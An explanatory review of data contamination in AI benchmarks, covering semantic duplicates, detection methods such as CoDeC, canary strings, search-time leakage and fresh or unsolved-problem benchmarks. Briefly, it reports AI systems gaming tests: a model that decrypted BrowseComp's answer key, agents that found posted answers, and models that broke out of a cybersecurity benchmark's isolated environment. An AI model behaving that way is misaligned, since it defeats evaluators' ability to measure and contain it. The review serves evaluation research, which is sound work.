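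The team searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and picked the closest matches to each test item. They then used a judge model to identify which matches were real duplicates.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the filters that AI companies describe in their reports removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

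The MBPP result is more secure than the CodeForces one because the single closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems, compared with only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. Checking more candidates gives the judge more chances to accept a false match. It examined at least 100 per problem, so even if it wrongly accepted only 1% of them, independently, 63% of problems without a duplicate would appear to have one. In a hand-checked sample it wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, although a stronger model then rechecked the pairs it had flagged. But the search covered only a hundredth of the pretraining data, so it must have missed many duplicates there.

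To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on the originals of both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points. The team used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, which contains several kinds of reasoning problems told as stories. The semantic duplicates of these mysteries are new stories with slightly altered plots.

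| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (paraphrases) | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

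On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not seen in training as on those it had. Leaving out the contaminated half would not have corrected the score, since the model scored about 87% on the other half instead of 66%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the whole benchmark but not at related ones.

The evidence for the second part of that claim is weak. The benchmark related to MuSR is another set of detective stories, and the model scored barely above chance on it, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. The one related to ZebraLogic consists of science questions. The closest match is HumanEval, which contains short Python tasks like those in MBPP, and the gain from semantic duplicates did carry over to it.

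The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement on MuSR may come from imitating that model's reasoning.

The team also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to each item were duplicates, or 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 texts. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. After ten passes through the data, the models' accuracy on unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on clean data.

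Most benchmarks probably gain less than this. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so basic that programmers write code for them all the time, and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. With 125 mysteries duplicated at once, 5% of the training data resembled a single benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the model trained on clean data getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

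### A fresh copy of GSM8K

In the experiments so far, researchers added the contamination themselves. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in models people were using, by testing them on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people in the style of GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new problems than on the originals.

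The comparison works only if GSM1k and GSM8K are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes.

The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points, and some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped substantially. The strongest models of the day, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Phi-2, a small model that dropped 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

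The strong models' developers may have filtered their data better, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. More likely, Mistral Large could do the arithmetic whether or not it had seen the problems. The inflation formula is consistent with this, since a model that can solve 95% of the items without having seen them can gain at most 5 points from seeing them.

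Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but there were large exceptions. One of the models with the biggest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data, which may have indirectly exposed it to GSM8K's solutions.

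GSM1k is also limited because its problems are so similar to GSM8K's that a model trained on thousands of problems like them would do well on both. The small drop in strong models' scores is good evidence that they hadn't just memorised the answers, but it doesn't show that they would do equally well on arithmetic in another form.

### Is it fair to train on the style of a test?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test to choose training data, without training on the test's items. They don't consider this malpractice, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, newer models appear to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. After an adjustment for this kind of training,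 old and new models follow the same trend, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the three work.

One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel trained each model on a single example with its answer, then on the test questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. After this training, the fine-tuned versions scored only slightly higher than the original.

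The researchers conclude that much of the reported progress in reasoning was familiarity with the task. Although the preparation used the test questions, models did about equally well on questions held back from it. Models trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead even after this preparation, so they had apparently learned more than the format.

Equal preparation doesn't erase differences in knowledge either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model trained without texts about dangerous biology scored low on a biology test only because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. Even after this model and an unfiltered one each received nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, the filtered model did significantly worse.

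The argument for preparing a model for a test is that an unprepared model can fail for trivial reasons, such as not knowing the expected answer format. Students look at past papers before an exam, and few people call that cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a stronger version of this argument, that if developers train models on every common task, poor generalisation beyond those tasks may not matter much in practice.

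A benchmark contains a small sample of tasks, but people use the score to judge a much wider ability. Training a model on tasks in the same style can raise the score without improving that ability. This is especially bad for tests of values. Anthropic found that training on scenarios similar to its blackmail test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but not in other situations.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different uses of the score in mind. If a company wants a model to write short Python functions, training it on thousands of them prepares it for the job, and a high MBPP score is evidence that the training worked. But the same score probably overstates the model's general reasoning ability. A developer who presents it as evidence of general reasoning should also report a reasoning test in a different form, preferably one on which the model scored well above chance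 before the training, so that a lack of improvement is informative.

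## Can contamination be detected after a model has been trained?

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for test items. Most AI companies keep that data secret, so outsiders usually have to look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Current methods can sometimes show that a model has seen a benchmark, but none can show that it hasn't.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for exact phrases. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, including two datasets that developers use for pretraining. The index is less than half the size of the text, and counting how often a phrase occurs takes seconds.

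To check a test question, the program cuts it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and looks up every string in the text. The question counts as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur there, suspicious if at least 20% but fewer than 80% do, and "dirty" if 80% or more do.

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes results for successive web crawls. The contaminated share of GSM8K was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after, presumably because a crawler sometimes finds a page with a copy of the dataset. A model's exposure can therefore depend on which month's crawl its developer used.

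A match doesn't always mean that the answers leaked. The highest figure for a pretraining dataset is 40.1%, for the reading test SQuAD. But for reading tests the program looks up the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

Exact search also misses reworded items. It marks fewer than 2% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, as dirty in every collection the system covers. But when Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning, they found a semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem. The two searches covered different data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Searching by meaning takes far more computation, however.

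### Reading a model's word probabilities

When the training data isn't available, the next best evidence of contamination is the probability the model gives to each token of a test item. Outsiders can calculate these probabilities for models they can download, but most commercial services don't provide them.

Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but also to text that is easy to predict, such as repetitive text. Most detection methods try to separate the two. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%, because an unseen text will probably contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities. Its successor, Min-K%++, also uses the probabilities of the other tokens that could have come next. Another method, Zlib, compares the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary compression program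 can shrink the text.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 detection methods on OLMo 2, a model with public training data. The seen and unseen texts were closely matched in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The two best methods had an average AUROC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of them, Zlib, is among the oldest and simplest. Min-K% scored 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56.

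GSM8K was an exception, as Zlib almost perfectly separated the problems in the largest OLMo 2 model's training data from those outside it (0.99). Other purpose-built maths datasets were also easier to detect than maths from forums and web pages, and the number of copies in the training data didn't explain this. Detection may therefore work better on some benchmarks than the average suggests.

When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts the model had seen in training with those it hadn't, the results changed by up to 0.42, and not always in the same direction. On web pages about maths, the simplest method appeared much better and Zlib much worse. If all the seen texts are old and all the unseen ones are new, a method can do well just by telling old text from new.

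Evidence about single items is weak, but a benchmark has hundreds of them, which can be tested together. One test compares the probability the model gives the items in their published order with the probability it gives them in random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles. The test works only if the published order was arbitrary (not from easy to hard, for instance) and the items stayed together in the training data.

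### How CoDeC works

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) is a newer method that also uses a whole benchmark. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) base it on the observation that models usually predict an unfamiliar text better after seeing an example of the same kind, which provides the format and vocabulary. If a model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little new information and may disrupt the model's recall of the memorised text.

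The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take one item and calculate the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens. Values closer to zero mean more confidence.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of it and calculate the average for the first item again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat for every item. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which the difference is negative.

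Here is an invented benchmark of five items:

| Item | Alone | After another item | Difference | Less confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −1.7 | +0.3 | No |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 | Yes |

The model became less confident on four items out of five, so the score is 80%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers. Five items are far too few in practice. With 100 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

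In the main test, CoDeC separated datasets that 13 models had been trained on from datasets they had not, with an AUROC of 99.9%. Zlib scored 89.6% and Min-K% scored 78.5%. But the unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training, and many differed in kind from the seen ones, which made the task easier than the one a benchmark builder faces.

CoDeC also gives high scores to data that is merely similar to what a model was trained on. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had never seen. They consider this useful, because training on questions similar to a test's also inflates test results. But a high CoDeC score can't show that the test questions themselves leaked. A developer who trained a model on GSM8K's official training problems, which is allowed, could be wrongly suspected of training on the test.

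### How well detection works on real benchmarks

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the training data was known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), counting inconclusive results as failures. Guessing yes or no would have been right about half the time.

CoDeC did not reliably distinguish between two parts of the same dataset. OLMo 2 was trained on GSM8K's training problems but not on its test problems, yet CoDeC flagged the test problems as contaminated for two of three model sizes and the training problems for only one.

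The second method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines signals such as Min-K% and Zlib over many items, then compares the suspect items with similar ones the model can't have seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets were random samples of the same text. On real benchmarks, it wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these questions differ from the test questions in difficulty or style, and that the method detected this difference instead.

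The third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a small language model write the comparison texts. With 2,000 documents to learn from, the model wrote such poor imitations that a classifier could easily spot them, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With far more data, the method was right in 23, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

Detecting individual pieces of code is also hard. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which entrants had to tell which code files a model had trained on. The organisers removed easy cases by training a simple classifier on the files' vocabulary and keeping only the files it got wrong. The winner had an AUROC of 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that entrants could not practise on. The other methods, including Min-K%, scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

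The winning method gives more weight to the parts of a file that reflect a programmer's own choices, such as comments and long variable names. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model. There were only two entries, so better methods may well be possible, but an AUROC of 0.77 is too low to justify accusing a developer over a single file.

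Later training can also weaken the traces of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on benchmark questions and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Several methods could detect the contamination before the reinforcement learning but performed close to chance afterwards, while most of the gain in benchmark scores remained. A developer could cause this unintentionally, since reinforcement learning normally follows fine-tuning.

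### Using only the model's answers

Outsiders can see only the outputs of most commercial models. They can still check for contamination by giving a model the start of a test item and asking it to continue. If it reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, as several models did when OpenAI probed them on SWE-bench Verified, the text was almost certainly in its training data.

A model's failure to reproduce a benchmark item is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that item. Shi and colleagues found that a method based on prompting models to reproduce text did no better than guessing, even on data that OLMo 2 had certainly trained on. Most models can't recite a text after seeing it only once or twice in training, and a developer may have trained them not to recite.

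Testers can also compare a model's scores on original and reworded items, or on items from before and after its training cutoff (the date of its newest training data). A model that relies on memory should do worse on the reworded or newer items.

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, compared two ways of giving a model test questions. In one, a copy of the model passed on each question in full for another copy to answer. In the other, several copies first deleted parts of the question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant text. Several models did better on the altered questions, even though the changes should only have made the questions harder. Song and colleagues think the fragments triggered memories of the test. However, the rewriting models may have added helpful hints, and with only 100 questions a gain of a few points could be luck.

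### Why a lower score on new items isn't proof

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original items and 72% on reworded ones. Memorization could explain the drop, but the new wording may also be longer, vaguer or wrong. Some models also score lower on unfamiliar wording even if they have never seen the originals. A lower score on newer items is similarly hard to interpret, since those items may be harder or concern events after the model's training.

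A control model, one that finished training before the benchmark existed, helps to separate these explanations. If its score drops from 70% to 64% on the same items, the new wording probably accounts for about 6 of the first model's 8 points. The remaining 2 points are well within the margin of error on most benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because a stronger model may cope better with awkward wording. Testers can also have people solve both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k.

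*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' performance on benchmark coding tasks and matched control tasks. The models appeared somewhat better at finding the right file to change in the benchmark tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. According to the study, even a clear difference would not have identified contamination as the cause.

A contaminated model can also show no drop in score on questions it wasn't trained on. In one case, training a model on variants of half the MuSR murder mysteries improved its score just as much on the other half.

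### What "none detected" means

A test that finds no contamination may have had little chance of finding any. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that a test should detect 80% of the time, if it raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the average gap, in standard deviations, between the detection scores of seen and unseen items.

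The team estimated this gap by training a small model on four copies of each of 200 SQuAD questions. The gap was about 1.0 for exact copies and 0.7 for paraphrases. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace. With a gap of 1.0, the smallest contaminated share that can be detected in a 500-item benchmark is 11%, or about 55 items. For paraphrases, it is 16%, or about 80 items.

If the training data contained paraphrases of only 50 items, the chance of detecting them would be slightly less than 50% by the same approximation. Yet by the formula in the previous section, a model that could otherwise solve 60% of the benchmark would gain 4 points from memorising all 50.

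These figures are probably optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues ran tests with the number of items the formula gave, the chance of detection was below 80% in all nine valid trials, though most of these involved few items. The formula also requires some examples known to be in the model's training data and others known not to be, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

### What a benchmark builder can report

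A benchmark builder without access to the training data can still publish each item's release date alongside the model's training cutoff. An item released after the cutoff can't have been in the training data, although a very similar older problem might have been.

Builders can also submit a benchmark to Infini-gram mini's monitoring system and report how many items appear in public web crawls. This makes sense only for items that are already public, since submitting secret ones would disclose them to a third party. The result shows how easily a developer could have collected the items by accident, but not whether any particular developer did.

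For downloadable models, CoDeC scores are most useful when compared with one another. If one model's CoDeC score on a benchmark is 85% and ten similar models score around 30%, its developer should be asked to explain the difference. For commercial models, the benchmark's builder can report any items the model recited, along with its scores on original and new items, their margins of error and a control model's results.

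These methods all give weaker evidence than a developer's own records, and Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable basis for trusting a score. A builder who finds nothing should at least report what the test could have found. "We found no sign of contamination, but could easily have missed paraphrases of 50 of the 500 items" is much more informative than "not contaminated".

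## How can a benchmark be built so that its answers stay out of training?

Contamination is hard to prove once a model has been trained, so benchmark builders try to prevent it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping the test secret blocks only one of five routes by which answers reach a model. The model may also have trained on the documents that the questions came from. Its training data may be newer than a question about an event and reveal the outcome. It may have trained on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern. Or it may look up the answer while taking the test.

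### Canary strings and encrypted files

The easiest defence is a canary string, a long random code that the builder puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can drop any document containing the code from their training data. Outsiders can also test whether a finished model has seen the code by giving it the start and asking for the rest. A typical code has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a model that has never seen it has practically no chance of guessing it.

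A canary string works only if it stays with the questions and developers choose to filter out text that contains it. The string gets lost when somebody pastes a question into a forum, translates it or prints it in a paper, and training text that happens to resemble a test question never had the string. A model that can complete the string has trained on some document that contains it, but that document could be an article about canary strings.

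A benchmark's builder can encrypt the questions and answers before publishing them, so that a model trained on the published text learns nothing useful. This doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. But testers need the key, so if anyone is to be able to run the benchmark, the key has to be public too. Encryption with a published key therefore prevents only accidental leaks into training. That was reasonable protection when the main danger was web crawlers, which don't look for keys, but an agent might look for one.

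### When a model looks up the answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a short AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database.

The leaks had little effect on the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that a review flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the highest-scoring run, in which several copies of the model worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right. Losing the other three lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%, well within the margin of error of about 1.9 points. The case matters more as a warning, because a public key will protect a benchmark less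 and less as agents improve.

Decrypting an answer key is unusual, but agents often come across test answers that other people have posted. This is search-time leakage, in which a model finds test answers on the web while it is taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on six medical benchmarks, mainly with an agent whose every search they could inspect. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 24% of the questions. Just before finding such a page, it had the right answer 19% of the time, and one step later 79%. (The team counted having no answer yet as wrong, which exaggerates the jump.)

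The team estimates that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, but this figure is doubtful. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the team counted only three for which the agent found leaked answers. Those three could add at most two points to the score.

Leaked answers may have a larger effect on MedMCQA, where web access raised the agent's score from 72% to 87%. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. If it would have got only 72% of them right without the leaks, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points gained. That estimate is probably too high, because searching would have helped with some of those questions even if their answers hadn't leaked.

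Leakage can also be widespread without affecting the score much. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But on a benchmark made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

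Testers can block known sources of answers and read the transcript of each run. When Anthropic tests a model on Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocks a list of sites and has a second model check every transcript for signs that the answer came from a page about the benchmark. People then review the flagged cases, and answers confirmed to have come from such a page count as wrong. An improved version of this check later found three cases that the original had missed.

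Wang and colleagues recommend going further by giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This makes leaks much easier to prevent and the test easier to repeat, but the agent no longer searches the web that its users search.

Cutting off the web isn't always enough to keep answers from a model. In a programming test, the fix may still be in the project's version history on the test computer. A capable agent may also break out of its isolated environment, as models taking a cybersecurity benchmark did in July 2026, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's builder can't certify in advance that a score is free of search-time leakage. Whoever runs the test has to check each run for leakage and report the findings with the score.

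### Held-out sets and the people who hold them

A held-out set is safer than an encrypted one because the builder never publishes its items. Many builders release a small part of the benchmark as a sample and keep the rest private. Epoch AI, for example, has published 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath and normally reports scores on the others.

The private part of a benchmark can still provide a clean score when a developer has trained on the public part. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has public training and test sets, as well as a "semi-private" set that the organisers use to test commercial models but don't publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported scores on the public test set and said that the company had trained the model only on the public training set. Anthropic later corrected this, saying it had mixed the two public sets and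 trained on part of the mixture. It replaced the public scores with scores on the semi-private set, which it had not used in training.

If the builder splits the items at random, a higher score on the public part is also a sign of contamination, but only a large gap means much. Suppose a model scores about 80% on two parts of 250 items each. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.07

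or 7 percentage points. A few memorised answers would be impossible to see.

When a benchmark's items are private, everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. That doesn't mean OpenAI has trained on the problems, but its competitors lack the same access and can't check. Outsiders could see only 12 problems, so they also had little chance of finding the errors that Epoch AI later corrected.

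Testing a commercial model sends its developer the questions but not the answers. The developer's staff or another model could still work out the answers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the benchmark's builder can't easily verify that it complies.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TRUCE, which offers two ways to test a model while keeping the benchmark private. Either the benchmark's owner runs the model on its own computers, or both sides use a secure computing environment that protects the model and the questions. The first requires a company to hand over its model, which few will do. Both make testing slower and more expensive, which is hardest on small open-source teams.

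Keeping a benchmark private doesn't help much if its questions come from public documents. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene caused a disease without reasoning about the evidence. That is a problem if the benchmark is presented as a test of diagnosing new cases rather than of genetics knowledge.

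### Questions newer than the model

A builder can also write questions about events after the model's training data ends. LiveBench replaces questions monthly, and LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming competitions.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much work it takes to keep answers out of training. Its 335 questions resemble those in BrowseComp, but each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the team built the set. The team started with databases of news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software flaws in which every record is dated. It removed famous events, which models might learn quickly, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total earnings. Writers turned the remaining facts into questions that take several searches to answer. Other people then looked for older pages that would reveal the answer. Three more people tried to solve each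 question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Without web access, every model tested got fewer than 2% of the new questions right, whereas one got 44.5% right on BrowseComp with four tries per question. With web access, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new answers probably aren't much harder to find by searching. The models seem to have relied on facts from their training to answer BrowseComp, even if its questions weren't in the training data.

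The questions are rather unnatural, however. One asks what year a flaw in an email marketing tool occurred, and identifies the flaw partly by its severity score, which is 0.7 points higher than another flaw's. Recent, obscure and permanent facts help keep answers out of training, but few people ask about such facts.

Questions about recent events also work only until models are trained on newer data. By October 2026, at least one leading model had training data running to June, which could have covered many of the events in a benchmark finished in May. Automation makes it easier to replace old questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), an early example, generated its questions from facts that had changed after a model's training cutoff.

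New questions also make it harder to measure progress. If the best score rises from 60% to 65% between March and June, the models may have improved or the June questions may be easier. Testing the same old model on both sets helps distinguish the two. If its score also rises five points, the June questions are probably easier.

### Questions written by a program

A program can produce new questions much faster than people can. The builder writes a template with blanks, a rule for filling them and a formula for the answer. A template based on the soda problem from GSM8K could be:

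*[Name] buys p packs of k sodas for a party. The n guests drink d sodas each. How many are left?*

The answer is p × k − n × d. If p runs from 2 to 9, k is 6, 12 or 24, n runs from 2 to 20 and d runs from 1 to 4, there are 8 × 3 × 19 × 4 = 1,824 combinations. The program then discards those in which the guests drink more than there is.

The variants aren't equally difficult. With 3 packs of 12 and 6 guests who drink 2 each, the answer is 36 − 12 = 24. With 7 packs of 24 and 19 guests who drink 3 each, it is 168 − 57 = 111. Both require two multiplications and a subtraction, but a weak model is more likely to make a mistake with the larger numbers. A new batch can therefore be harder than the last by chance, or because someone widened the range of numbers. The builder can limit this by keeping the numbers similar in size and giving every model the same variants. Some variants will also be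 unrealistic, such as two guests sharing 216 sodas.

Generated questions are good at exposing rote memorisation. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on hundreds of copies of the MATH test, and the models scored almost zero once the numbers in the problems changed. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes a similar test, in which models trained on a benchmark's questions improved much more on those questions than on follow-up questions generated from the benchmark.

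But a model can learn the template, especially if the program is public and a developer uses it to generate a million training examples. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect a capable model, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant sentence. They should then report scores on both the original and changed versions, with margins of error. A large drop suggests that the model had learned a pattern instead of the skill.

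Templates also limit what a benchmark can test. They work well for arithmetic, logic puzzles and simple database queries, where a formula gives the answer, but not for tasks like writing a good legal opinion, which have no such formula.

### Questions nobody has answered

An answer that nobody knows can't be in the training data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore built a benchmark from open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than 1,200 Erdős problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the open problems that seemed most interesting and difficult. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

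One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each number.

There is no answer key, so the model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program confirms that the model has proved or disproved exactly the stated conjecture, without adding assumptions. The model can't search the web, but it has a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

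In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, but this didn't count because it cost too much, at $405. With extra attempts and larger budgets, the model solved five problems in total, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

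By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of the solutions in a single release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by that date had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions.

When newer models do, Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. But this makes the benchmark smaller and harder. If Epoch AI had to leave out all 17, GPT-6 Astra's official score would fall from 2 out of 68 conjectures to 0 out of 51.

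A correct proof of an open problem is excellent evidence of ability, but failure is harder to interpret, because a model may find a valid argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier that year, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from proving a known result that Lean's library didn't yet include.

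Few fields allow this kind of test, because it requires a way to recognise a right answer that nobody has seen before. Even in mathematics, it works only for problems that somebody can state precisely in Lean. Two other benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use problems whose answer is an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a particular graph. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems need a general proof instead. The object may also not exist, and FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

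Human experts can judge answers that a program can't. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not yet published. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees on each. This approach could work in other fields, but referees would have to review a new set of answers for every new model.

Forecasting questions are another option, because nobody knows the answers yet. But the tester can't score a forecast until the event happens, which may take months, and the question no longer works after that.

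### Datasets that models can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark in a form that lets a model answer the questions but not train on them. Their idea depends on a difference between learning and answering in the transformer, the design behind most language models.

Training on a text requires its tokens, because the loss depends on how well the model predicts each one. When a model answers a question, it first converts the question's tokens into a large set of numbers called the key-value cache. It can then write the answer using the cache and one more set of numbers for the last token, without the question's text.

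A benchmark's builder could run each question through a widely used model and publish the resulting numbers with the answer in plain text, while keeping the question's text secret. Al-Lawati and colleagues say the numbers must meet three conditions: nobody can feasibly turn them back into text, a model gives about the same answers from them as from the text, and testers can translate them for use with other models.

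They give reasons to think this is possible, but report no experiment in which a model takes a benchmark this way. The biggest gap in the evidence is translation between models. One model can't use another's cache without translation, and the evidence that translation works comes mainly from research on connecting parts of different networks or transferring small add-ons between models. A benchmark's developers would need to show that the translation doesn't favour models similar to the one that encoded the questions. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the translation was poor.

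The cache may also fail to keep the questions secret. Researchers have recovered text from the caches of models with an older design, though the attack works much less well on many newer ones. A simpler attack would be to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question, since a model that can answer a question can usually quote it. Adding noise to the cached numbers might prevent this, but it might also make the answers worse.

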